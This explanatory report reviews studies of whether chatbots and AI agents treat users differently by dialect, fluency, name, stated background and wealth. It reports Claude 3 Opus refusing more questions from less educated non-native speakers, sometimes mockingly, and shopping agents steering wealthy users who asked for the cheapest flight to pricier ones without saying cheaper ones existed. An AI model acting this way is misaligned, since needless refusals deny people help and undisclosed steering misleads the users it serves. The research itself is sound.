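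The researchers gave the same 5,000 requests to 34 downloadable models and had another language model score the answers from 1 to 5. The scoring model was given a good translation of the original Chinese, so it could compare each answer with what the person had wanted. Answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for each step up the four-point fluency scale, depending on the dimension. For comparison, answers from a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher.

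A gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points per step is small, but someone who is weak on one dimension is often weak on the others too. The range covers four dimensions and leaves out organisation, because its scores overlapped too much with the rest for the researchers to separate its effect. With one effect at 0.04, one at 0.14 and the other two in between, improving by one step on all four would add 0.26 to 0.46 points. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top, which is three steps, would add about 0.8 to 1.4 points out of five. These totals assume that the effects add up and that every step has the same effect, and both assumptions may be only approximately true.

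### When spelling matters

Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes in a request affect the answer less than the request's broader qualities, such as organisation and vocabulary. Their conclusion holds for how the answers were written but not for their quality.

Models did not copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but requests with thin content, loose organisation or limited vocabulary tended to get answers that were weaker in the same ways. The researchers checked this in only three models. The likely reason for the difference is that models have learned to spell correctly whatever the customer writes, but match their detail and vocabulary to the request. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a complaint to a retailer may therefore get a letter with perfect spelling that is still less persuasive than a fluent writer's.

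Content and mechanics had the largest effects on the judge's scores for overall answer quality, while vocabulary and language use (grammar) had smaller effects. When the researchers compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped, organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar went with worse answers. This odd result may mean that the five dimensions are too closely related to separate cleanly.

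FABLE is therefore more consistent with the Rufus audit than its conclusion suggests. Spelling mistakes do harm when they make it harder to tell what the customer wants. In a long request for help with an email, the rest of the text usually makes a misspelled word clear. A shopping question may be only five or six words long, and if the typo is in the product's name, the system may search for the wrong thing.

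Missing content can do more harm than bad spelling. Suppose a customer writes to the washing machine retailer, "I buyed washing mashine 14 month ago, is brocken, what can do?" The message has several mistakes but contains everything the bot needs. Another customer writes, "I have a problem with my machine and I am not satisfied." Her English is correct, but the bot can't tell her whether the guarantee applies unless it asks when she bought the machine and what is wrong with it.

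This also points to a weakness in the study. The instructions for the lowest content level asked for vague or off-topic ideas, so some of those translations may have left out part of the request. The judge saw the full request and would then have marked down answers for missing details the model was never given. This probably doesn't explain most of the effect, because people who checked 100 translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning. But answers to a native speaker who wrote vaguely would have been marked down too.

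The requests were all for writing tasks such as summaries, stories and emails, and a model imitated the learners' English. The judge's scores also correlated only moderately with people's (0.55). The study is good evidence that unclear requests get worse answers from many models, but the figure of 0.04 to 0.14 shouldn't be applied directly to a helpline.

### Better understanding, more stereotypes

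In Fleisig and colleagues' study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, described earlier, native speakers also rated answers to the non-standard varieties 19% worse for stereotyping and 25% worse for demeaning content.

GPT-4 understood people better than GPT-3.5 and came across as warmer and friendlier, but its answers contained 18% more stereotyping. A company that tested only whether its bot understood dialect would have seen only the improvement. The study also found that asking the models to imitate the writer's style led to poorer comprehension and especially strong stereotyping. Telling a bot to tailor its tone to the customer's background could therefore make its answers to dialect speakers worse.

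*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in newer models. According to the paper, more than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect. The researchers paired 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with versions in standard German. They then asked ten models to compare the two writers.

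In one task, the models assigned adjectives such as "educated" or "sloppy" to one writer or the other. The score adds two shares and subtracts 1. The first is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype of dialect speakers, and the second is the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite stereotype. If both are four out of five, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that every adjective followed the stereotype. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for treating dialect writers as uneducated. (The press release, Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025), refers to GPT-5, but the study used the smaller model.)

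In the other task, the models had to choose, for example, which writer to send to a stall hiring psychiatrists and which to one hiring farmworkers. The score is the share of choices that follow the stereotype minus the share that go against it. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on education, so about 95% of its choices followed the stereotype. Across all models and traits, the bias was significant in 117 of 120 combinations.

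Unfamiliar spelling can't explain all of this. Bui and colleagues also altered about half the words in the standard German texts at random, and the models generally rated the writers of real dialect less favorably than the writers of the altered texts. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. Telling a model that someone writes in dialect often had an even stronger effect than showing it dialect text.

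These scores exaggerate how much bias a customer is likely to meet. When a model must give one job to each of two strangers and has no other information about them, a slight bias can lead to the same choice nearly every time. A customer asking about a guarantee isn't competing with anyone, and the study didn't measure whether dialect speakers got worse answers. Neither did Valentin Hofmann and colleagues' well-known test with paired tweets. But the bias could matter if a company asks a model to describe a customer for a human agent, or to decide whose complaint looks most credible.

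### English and Spanish

The gap can be wider when customers write in another language. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, asked six chatbots the same questions about US elections in English and Spanish. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, but only 55% of the Spanish ones, a difference of 16 percentage points that the report sometimes calls "16 percent". The Spanish answers were about one and a half times as likely to be unsatisfactory (45% against 29%).

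All six models did worse in Spanish, though by very different amounts:

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Change in Spanish (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | −7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | more than −20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | −14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | more than −20 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | more than −20 |

The questions covered 15 topics in each of ten states, so each model answered 150 in each language. ISD asked each question only once, and a seven-point drop on 150 questions could be partly due to chance. The overall gap is based on 900 answers in each language and is much more reliable.

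About 10 points of the 16-point gap came from answers that got the main point right but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or an accepted form of identification. The other six points or so came from outdated or false answers, which made up 12% of the English answers and 18% of the Spanish ones. Only 42% of the Spanish answers to "Can I vote by mail?" were complete, 35 points lower than in English. The Spanish answers weren't shorter, so a customer couldn't have told from their length that anything was missing.

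The cause is unclear. According to ISD, De la Fuente has suggested that fewer sources are available in Spanish. But the report found that each model relied on much the same kinds of source in both languages, and it attributes the gap more to omission than to missing knowledge. Some models may have searched less often. Answers with no citations, which suggest the model hadn't searched, were complete only a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish.

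The gap almost disappeared when the questions contained a false claim about elections, such as one about voting machines. The chatbots rejected the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. News organisations have often debunked such claims, and rejecting one takes less detail than explaining how to vote. A company that tested its bot's Spanish answers only on obvious falsehoods would conclude that they were as good as its English ones.

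More specific questions also got more complete answers, whatever the language. Utah asks people who vote by post to write four digits from an identity document on the ballot envelope, but still counts a ballot without them if the signature matches. When ISD asked directly about the digits, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this fallback. When it asked three broader questions about postal voting, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits and 4 explained the fallback. Someone who already knows about the digits is therefore more likely to learn that a ballot can count without them.

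ISD deliberately chose states with recent changes or disputes, so chatbots would probably do better elsewhere. It also tested five of the six models through developer APIs rather than the apps that voters use. Still, questions about voting resemble many customer questions because both concern rules with deadlines and exceptions. An answer that correctly says the washing machine is under guarantee but doesn't mention the refund would be incomplete by ISD's standard.

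### Customer service in other languages

Other tests also have an AI agent serve a simulated customer, for example by changing an order or rebooking a flight. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) adapted one of these tests to Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. With everything in English, three models completed an average of 62% of tasks. When only the conversation was in another language, they completed 61%. When the company's policies, customer records and descriptions of software tools were in that language too, the average fell to 51%, ranging from 45% in Thai to 58% in Mandarin.

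The one-point drop and ISD's 16 points come from tests that measured different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Nguyen and colleagues mainly checked whether the agent left the records in the right state at the end. An agent can cancel the right order and still fail to tell the customer about a refund deadline.

A language model translated the tests, and bad translation probably caused some of the 11-point drop to 51%, although it's hard to say how much. *J-tau* (2026), a customer service test written for Japanese, argues that machine translation degrades the data and makes conversations unnatural. Native speakers who checked about 1,000 passages from SEATauBench found only four mistakes serious enough to change the correct action or result, along with 132 minor ones. But the researchers also approved 2,894 corrections for a later version of the test, so the published scores come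 from the uncorrected text.

Voice agents can also serve customers worse in some languages than in others. In *τ-Multilingual*, Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026) ran 4,500 simulated calls with voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Several of the researchers work for Sierra, which sells customer service agents. Compared with English, the agents' task completion rate was at most 3.2 percentage points lower in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi, but 8.4 points lower in Mandarin and 14.7 points lower in Korean.

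Much of the loss came at the start of the call, when the agent had to find the customer's record. The four OpenAI and Google set-ups found the exact record in 81–85% of English calls, but in only 26–56% of Korean calls and 60–74% of Mandarin calls. Korean and Mandarin speakers put the family name first, and the agents often entered the two names in the wrong order. For example, an agent might search for Kim Minji as someone with the first name Kim. Even if she spoke clearly and the agent understood her problem, it would not see her guarantee.

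Two text systems completed 82.0% of the tasks in Korean, compared with 40.9% for the voice agents. The text systems used different and probably stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speech, but it does show that the tasks could be done in Korean.

In a small trial, the researchers changed the names in customer records from Roman letters to the script of the customer's language. One OpenAI agent then completed five more tasks out of 30 in Mandarin but eight fewer in Hindi, and the Google agent's results didn't change in either language. A company that changes how it stores names to help one group of callers would therefore need to test the change separately for each other group.

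## Do answers change with who the customer seems to be?

Two customers can send a bot the same words and get different answers, because the bot may also have their name, biography or entire inbox. The size of the difference depends on the signal. A first name barely changes the answers OpenAI's models give in ordinary chats, but a few lines about a user's schooling and origins led one model from 2024 to refuse about three times as many questions. Signs of wealth affect newer models too. In a 2026 study, eight of 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to richer users who had made the same request.

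### Names in ChatGPT

In a large OpenAI study, Eloundou and colleagues replayed real users' opening messages under different names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, either from its memory of an earlier conversation or from a profile called Custom Instructions that the user had filled in. The researchers used 1.1 million messages that paying users had sent between late 2023 and early January 2024. They sorted these into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, and tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. The tasks covered just under a third of what people asked, so they also tested a random sample of all chats.

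GPT-4o marked the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and tone. There was no statistically significant difference in quality between answers to men's and women's names, or between answers to white-sounding names and Asian-, Black- or Hispanic-sounding ones. This is fairly reassuring for anyone who worries that a bot gives worse information to customers with Black-sounding names, although it relies on one OpenAI model to mark another.

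Harmful gender stereotypes were rare. In the random sample, the net rate (pairs of answers that matched a stereotype minus pairs that reversed it) was below 0.1% for every model. Open-ended tasks had higher rates. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2%, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task. A helpline bot probably has fewer opportunities to stereotype than a chatbot that writes fiction, because a question about a guarantee usually has one right answer, while a story lets the model choose the hero's sex, job and temperament.

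Even when the average is low, the name can matter a great deal for some requests. In the "ece" request from the section on measurement, Ashley got education projects far more often than Anthony, apparently because the name influenced which of the abbreviation's two meanings the system chose. Retail customers send ambiguous messages too. If both wrote "I need a new washer", Ashley could be shown washing machines and Anthony tap washers, and neither reply would look biased on its own.

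The effect also depends on how the name reaches the model. For GPT-4o mini, stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from Custom Instructions. OpenAI put a message around Custom Instructions telling the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests and should be ignored unless a request directly concerned it. That message may explain the lower rate, though the study didn't test it separately.

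Racial stereotypes generally scored lower than gender stereotypes, except in travel. For example, the model might recommend an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name. The scores for race are less trustworthy than those for gender because the model judge agreed less closely with people about race.

Some differences were too small for any one user to notice. The judge picked the answer given to a user with a woman's name as having simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Human raters agreed only moderately with the judge about which language was simpler, so a reader might notice even less of a difference.

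### Before and after reinforcement learning

Eloundou and colleagues compared four finished models with earlier copies of each. The earlier copies had learned from example answers but had not yet been through reinforcement learning, the training for high scores described above. The comparison used 19 sets of messages, most of them from tasks that had shown bias. Stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times higher in the earlier copies. GPT-4o mini improved the most and GPT-4 Turbo the least.

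One user had typed "What is 44:4". With the name Melissa, the early copy of GPT-4o mini described this as a ratio of adults to infants. With the name Anthony, it described a ratio of chromosomes to crossovers, used in genetic algorithms. The finished model divided 44 by 4 and answered 11 for both names. In this case the stereotype may have disappeared mainly because the model got better at understanding the question and so gave both users the same correct answer. The study couldn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of any other fixes OpenAI made at the same stage.

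### Names in newer models

OpenAI still uses a version of this test on new models. The system card for GPT-5.5, a report released with the model in 2026, describes conversations in which a user introduces themselves as Ashley or Brian and then asks for something such as a fairy tale. GPT-4o compares the answers, looking for harmful stereotypes. The scores, where lower is better, were 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.0100 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 level with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of the other two, so the scores show no steady improvement.

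These scores aren't comparable with the 0.1% in the original study, although they are about ten times higher. The newer test uses more than 600 difficult requests, which OpenAI picked because GPT-4o mini had shown a lot of bias on them. OpenAI then divides the result by ten to allow for the difficulty. Requests chosen from an older model's failures could miss stereotypes that are peculiar to newer models. The test also compares only men's and women's names, so it doesn't measure racial bias. OpenAI used the same test for the later GPT-5.6 models, with GPT-4o still as the judge.

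### When the name belongs to someone else

Names had a much larger effect in *What's in a Name?*, the audit by Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, but there the name belonged to someone the user was asking about. Nyarko describes the results in a Stanford HAI interview, *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024). When asked how much to pay for a used bicycle, GPT-4 suggested about $150 if the seller had a white-sounding name, such as Logan Becker, and $75 if the seller had a Black-sounding name, such as Jamal Washington. For a car, it suggested $18,000 and $16,000 respectively.

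The audit used 42 question templates about purchases, chess, elections, sport and job offers. Names associated with Black women led to the worst outcomes overall, but the models rated Black basketball players above white ones. In chess, they favoured men over women but showed no racial gap.

Eloundou and colleagues distinguish "first-person" fairness, toward the user, from "third-person" fairness, toward the people the user asks about. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, so OpenAI's low rates don't contradict the bicycle prices. The questions also differed, since someone who asks what to offer for "a bicycle" gives the model almost no information except the name. Nyarko suggests that if sellers with Black-sounding names tend to get less for their cars in the online ads a model learned from, the model will repeat the pattern.

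Adding detail about the item, such as specifying a 2015 Toyota Corolla, narrowed the gap in some cases and widened it in others. When the question gave a reference price, the car's guidebook value of $15,000, the model suggested the same price whatever the seller's name.

GPT-4 is obsolete, and a current model might not give the same prices. The result is still relevant to a shop that buys used goods, because its customers are the sellers. If the washing machine retailer lets its bot make trade-in offers without a price list, the bot might offer Jamal Washington less than Logan Becker for the same machine.

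### What a biography changed in 2024

Customers sometimes tell a bot about themselves, and companies can also give it a customer's profile. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested how such information affected answers from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. They put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country. They counted correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, and compared them with the results without a biography.

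On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. On the science questions, the effect of education was clear only in Claude. Llama 3's drop was borderline significant, and GPT-4's was too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy dropped most for users who had little education and were also non-native speakers.

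The effect of the user's country depended on the model and the user's education. When the biographies described highly educated people, GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed similarly for Americans, Chinese and Iranians. Claude did worse for the Iranians, but better for both Chinese users and the American man than with no biography. For less educated users, accuracy fell in most cases, whatever their country.

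Part of the lost accuracy came from refusals, which didn't count as correct answers. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. The other models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, refused 0.03% and 1.83% of these users' questions, both slightly less than with no biography.

The researchers also read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of those Claude gave to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Some replies imitated broken English. In another reply, Claude declined because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude often gave other users the correct answer to a question it had refused. It also avoided certain topics, including female health and nuclear power, with less educated users from Iran or Russia.

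Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The models may have learned a prejudice against non-native speakers from their training text, and raters who knew little about a topic may have rewarded answers that matched their own mistaken beliefs. The refusals might instead come from training that pushed Claude too far toward avoiding misinforming people. The study didn't test these explanations.

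The biographies probably exaggerated the effect. A language model wrote many of them, and the researchers acknowledge that the biographies are caricatures. Few customers describe their background when they ask about a guarantee, and a typical customer profile contains an address and some past orders rather than a biography.

These three models are now out of date, and the newer studies described earlier measured slightly different things. *The Personalization Trap* tested emotional understanding, and Zhou and colleagues varied how users wrote, not the background they stated. Neither study gives a refusal rate for a customer who writes perfect English and mentions that she left school at fourteen. Stated background plausibly still matters, but the 11% figure shouldn't be applied to current versions of Claude.

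### Thirty-two people called Alex

Unlike a name, wealth is obviously relevant to what a person might buy. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested how AI agents respond to a user's wealth when they shop on the user's behalf. The agents were general assistants with neutral instructions, and no shop had told them to sell anything. Prices were fixed, so an agent could affect what the user paid only through its recommendations.

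Each agent had to recommend five options from a catalogue of 200. One catalogue listed flights from Denver to Chicago at $91 to $883, and another listed health insurance plans at $85 to $1,350 a month. The third listed PhD programmes in computer science, which ranged from paying the student $20,000 a year to costing $61,000.

The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, to cover every combination of five attributes: wealthy or short of money, an executive or an hourly worker, healthy or chronically ill, settled or in a crisis, and from a rich or a poor neighbourhood. Every wealthy Alex therefore had a counterpart who was short of money but had the same job, health, circumstances and neighbourhood.

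An Alex could ask for any suitable option, the cheapest, the best, or one that met a fixed limit, such as a flight under $200. The researchers combined each request with five opening lines, such as "I'm planning ahead for next year", which made 20 versions. They tested every combination of 32 users, 20 versions, 13 ways the agent could learn about the user, 13 models and three catalogues, for a total of 324,480 runs. They also did a small number of runs in which the agent knew nothing about the user.

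The main measure is the difference between two averages:

gap = average recommended price for the 16 wealthy users − average recommended price for the 16 poor users

Here each user's price is the average of the five recommendations, averaged again over the 20 versions of the request. The twins also provide a test of significance. If wealth made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to lean either way, and the chance of all 16 leaning the same way would be 2/2¹⁶, or about 1 in 33,000. (The study's test also takes the size of each difference into account.)

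With access to the user's profile, Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest flight gap, at $198. These are the gaps for five of the 13 models:

| Model | Flights, full profile | Flights, finances hidden | Flights, job hidden | Insurance per month, full profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $224 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $197 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $117 | $191 |
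| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $123 | $122 |
| GPT-5 nano | $13 | −$2 | $25 | $56 |

These averages include the requests with a price limit, where most of the capable models had almost no gap, so the gaps were probably larger for users who didn't mention price.

More capable models weren't safer. Within the GPT-5 family, the flight gap grew with model size, although the newer GPT-5.5 had a slightly smaller gap than GPT-5. Models also didn't always act on the information they read. GPT-5 nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of runs but hardly used them to choose flights, while Qwen3.5-9B looked them up in 95% of runs and had a flight gap of $138. GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models looked them up every time without being asked.

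The 32 users are extreme cases. In one pair of emails, the wealthy Alex reports capital gains of $847,000 and the poor one earns $31,400 a year. Most real customers fall in between, so the gaps between them should usually be smaller. The researchers also left out five of the 39 combinations of model and catalogue, because in those cases the models too often recommended items that didn't exist.

### What an inbox gives away

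In some runs, the agent had no profile and had only Alex's inbox to go on. The inbox held ten emails, two for each attribute, and the subject lines were the same for wealthy and poor users. When the agent could see only the subject lines, no model showed a significant gap. When it could open all ten emails, the flight gap was, on average, about a third as large as with the profile.

Limiting the agent to two emails widened the flight gap for some models. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $248 with two emails and $59 with all ten, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was $175 and $91. The researchers suspect that the other emails dilute the effect of the financial ones. When Gemini could open only two emails, it chose both financial ones in 97% of runs, so a user who limits how much an agent may read can't assume that it will skip financial details.

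Income was not hard to infer here, since it can be read almost directly from a tax email. But people who let an agent sort their email may not realise that the same emails could affect which flights it shows them.

### Asking for the cheapest flight

Some agents took wealth into account even when the user asked for the cheapest flight. For these requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. In their discussion, Priyanshu and colleagues mistakenly describe this $208 difference as the amount above the cheapest option. About 50 of the 200 flights in the catalogue cost less than roughly $200, so the five cheapest must have averaged less than that, well below the $336 average for wealthy users.

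When users asked for the cheapest flight, the gap was $21 for GPT-5 and only $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, even though Claude had the largest gap across all requests. Most of Claude's tailoring therefore happened when users had not asked it to save money.

The agents rarely disclosed that they were making a trade-off. In most cases they presented a more expensive flight without mentioning that a cheaper one existed. A user who had asked for the cheapest flight would assume this was it, so the reply is misleading even if the flight is a good one.

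A price limit reduced the gap more than the word "cheapest" did. With a limit, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is partly arithmetic, since an agent that keeps to flights between $91 and $200 can't have a gap above $109. But the limit also gives the model a number to follow, like the guidebook value in the car example, whereas a model's interpretation of "cheap" may depend on what the user seems able to afford.

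### Does it help to hide the data?

Hiding the user's finances reduced the flight gap to between −$11 and $17 in all 13 models. The study's design made this result almost certain, so it is weak evidence that privacy settings help. Half of the wealthy Alexes do hourly work and half live in poor neighbourhoods, and the same is true of the poor Alexes. Once their finances are hidden, nothing in the profile distinguishes the two groups. An agent could recommend expensive flights to every executive, and the gap would still be zero, because both groups contain the same number of executives.

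Real customers' wealth correlates with their jobs and addresses. Suppose an agent recommends flights that cost $100 more to anyone from a rich neighbourhood, where 80% of wealthy customers live but only 20% of the others. Even if the agent couldn't see customers' finances, it would show wealthy customers flights that cost 100 × (0.80 − 0.20) = $60 more on average. Priyanshu and colleagues warn that related details can reveal a customer's wealth, which is very likely true, but their profile experiment wasn't designed to measure how much those details reveal.

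Hiding the user's job widened the flight gap in 12 of the 13 models, usually by a modest amount. The researchers think the agents relied more on the financial details once one of the other clues was gone. The largest increase they highlight is for GPT-5.5 on insurance, but the paper reports it inconsistently. In the introduction and the full results, hiding the job raises the gap from $122 a month to $171, an increase of 40%. Elsewhere the paper describes a 40% increase to $151 when either the job or the neighbourhood is hidden. But a rise from $122 to $151 is only 24%, and the full results give a gap of $131 with the neighbourhood hidden, an increase of 7%. The $151 may be an average of $171 and $131, since it is exactly halfway between them.

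### When does tailoring serve the customer?

Priyanshu and colleagues accept that a price gap alone is not evidence of harm. A wealthy traveller may prefer a comfortable seat, and someone who lives from one payday to the next may be glad if the agent starts with flights they can afford. Good shop assistants often make guesses like this. Eloundou and colleagues mention a similar argument, that tailoring answers to the groups that names suggest could make the answers more useful on average in some contexts. But they also point out that a name is an unreliable guide to who somebody is.

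Nyarko illustrates the difficulty with a chatbot that gives investment advice. People with less money should generally take fewer risks, and Americans with Black-sounding names have less money on average. A bot that gave customers with such names more cautious advice might therefore have more satisfied users in the long run. Suppose that 60% of customers with one set of names need cautious advice, compared with 40% of those with another set, and that the two sets are equally large. If the bot ignores names and gives everybody the same advice, it is right for 50% of customers. If it goes by the name, it is right for 60%, but it could avoid most of the remaining mistakes by asking customers how much money they have.

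Nyarko doesn't settle whether a company should ever use names in this way, but argues that the company should decide this consciously rather than inherit the practice from a model without noticing.

Tailoring is harder to defend when it overrides what the customer has said. If wealthy and poor travellers both ask for the cheapest flight, showing the wealthy more expensive ones requires assuming that they didn't quite mean what they said. Reading "cheapest" as "cheapest acceptable" might justify skipping a miserable flight with two stops, but it would justify skipping it for poor travellers too, since they don't enjoy those flights either.

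People also disagree about whether permission to read information for one task is permission to use it for every other. Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity holds that personal information should be used only in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. Priyanshu and colleagues argue that an agent breaches this norm if it uses an email about a pension to choose a flight, even if the user is better off as a result. A supporter of personal agents could reply that people connect their inboxes so that the agent can learn about them.

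Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, agents with access to personal information recommended flights that cost an average of $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poor ones. For insurance, the changes were +$172 and −$14 a month, and the $14 could be due to chance. The increases for wealthy users were larger than the savings for poor ones, which is a reason to suspect that the agents favour sellers. However, this difference doesn't prove it, because an agent that already recommends fairly cheap plans to users it knows nothing about can't go much lower.

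It is also unclear whether the tailoring was good advice. The agents tended to recommend insurance with lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer contributes) to wealthy users. Yet a wealthy person can easily pay a large deductible, which could ruin someone with no savings. In the PhD catalogue, wealthier users tended to see higher-ranked universities, and poorer users fully funded places. Funding matters more to a poor applicant, but one who would have taken on some debt to attend a higher-ranked university may never learn that this was an option.

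The washing machine retailer could face the same choice with only a customer's order history to go on. Suppose she has bought expensive appliances before and now asks for a reliable washer. If the bot shows her only £900 machines, it relies on a guess about her budget without telling her. She can correct that guess if the bot starts with a £900 machine, explains that it did so because of her past orders, and shows a reliable £450 machine beside it. A customer who has just lost her job would need to see the cheaper machine, because her order history would still make her look well off.

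## Why do tests disagree, and how far can they be trusted?

Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of ChatGPT's answers when they changed users' names, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that three chatbots became less accurate for some users when they added a short biography. A company that had read only the first study would be reassured, and one that had read only the second would be alarmed. The results don't contradict each other, because the studies differed in nearly every part of their design.

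### Names against biographies

The two studies mostly varied different traits. The names suggested gender and race, while most of the biographies stated the user's education, command of English and country. A model that treats Ashley and Anthony alike may still treat users differently depending on their education. A name is also a weaker signal, because the model has to infer the user's gender and race from it.

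The tests also used different questions. Eloundou and colleagues replayed real requests, whereas Poole-Dayan and colleagues used exam questions and found the clearest drops in accuracy on a set that often leads models to repeat common misconceptions. A small influence causes more errors when a model is already close to making one. Suppose a biography multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by 1.5. An error rate of 50% would rise to 60%, while an error rate of 1% would rise to about 1.5%. The same effect could therefore lower accuracy by ten percentage points on an exam and half a point in ordinary use.

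Exams also have answer keys. Eloundou and colleagues relied on GPT-4o to mark the answers, and it may have missed some confident mistakes.

Differences between models explain only part of the disagreement. Nearly all the extra refusals came from Claude 3 Opus, but OpenAI's own GPT-4 also lost accuracy on the misconception questions.

The effect of caricatured biographies is harder to assess. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted some of their biographies from real ones of PhD students on the web, to compare highly educated users from different countries. GPT-4 and Llama 3 may have treated these users alike because the biographies were realistic, or because they all described highly educated people. Claude still did worse for Iranians, and on the misconception questions it did worse for women than for men, so exaggerated biographies can't be the whole explanation.

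Tests probably disagree mostly because they signal who the user is in different ways and ask questions of different difficulty. A tester could separate these two explanations by giving one model both real requests and exam questions, and pairing each in turn with a name, a realistic profile and a caricature.

### The paired tweets

The best-known evidence of prejudice against a dialect comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard English, and asked what the writers were like, without mentioning race. One of the tweets in African American English begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The researchers compared how likely each model was to continue the prompt with words such as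 "intelligent" or "lazy".

GPT-4 linked African American English most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Asked directly about African Americans, it gave only flattering top words, such as "passionate" and "intelligent". The models also matched writers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of dialect writers and 62.1% of the others. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of dialect writers and 22.8% of the others.

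Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more of this hidden prejudice. All 12 models are now obsolete, but Bui and colleagues' results on German dialects suggest that the pattern persists in newer models.

The main comparison used 2,019 dialect tweets that paid workers had rewritten in standard English. Harvey and her co-authors, who audited Rufus, object to these pairs in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. The workers had instructions to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms and remove emoticons, so the standard versions were also more formal. They were also supposed to keep most swear words, but in over 10% of pairs the original contained more swearing than the rewrite.

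Swearing alone is unlikely to explain the results. Suppose 10% of pairs differed in swearing and the other 90% showed no gap in convictions. The extra swearing would then have to raise the conviction rate in that 10% by 66 points to produce the overall gap of 6.6 points. Formality is the more serious problem, because it probably differs in most pairs.

Hofmann and colleagues' paper already contains a partial answer. They ran a second comparison with 2,000 unedited tweets in each variety and got broadly the same results. The tweets came from the collection that Harvey and colleagues later recommended as a fairer source. They weren't translations of each other, so the two sets could differ in topic or swearing, but no worker had tidied one of them. Hofmann and colleagues also tested eight features of the dialect separately, including "finna" (about to) and a missing "is", and each one triggered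 the stereotypes.

The prejudice was therefore probably real, although the paired tweets may have exaggerated it. Its effect on customers is much less clear, because the test asked a model to sentence people based on a single tweet, which no helpline does.

### Stating an identity or writing in dialect

*Dialect vs Demographics*, the 2026 study by Haq and Saldías, compared the two kinds of signal directly. It took 2,219 unfinished sentences from a Wikipedia-based test set, such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion", and asked Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 to respond in one sentence. It used six versions of each request. Three stated that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The other three gave no biography and put the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the informal English of Singapore.

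As mentioned earlier, Qwen never refused. Gemma's refusal rate varied widely:

| Version of the request | Refusals by Gemma 3 |
|---|---|
| Standard English, no biography | 4.5% |
| African American English, no biography | 5.4% |
| Singlish, no biography | 0.8% |
| Standard English, "Black" | 28.9% |
| Standard English, "White" | 20.7% |
| Standard English, "Singaporean" | 18.8% |

Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which writing in dialect gets a user past the model's defences. Their figures don't support this for African American English. Gemma refused requests in that dialect slightly more often than requests in standard English without a biography, and only Singlish lowered the refusal rate. The large difference is between requests with a biography and requests without one, and even the white user's biography more than quadrupled the refusal rate.

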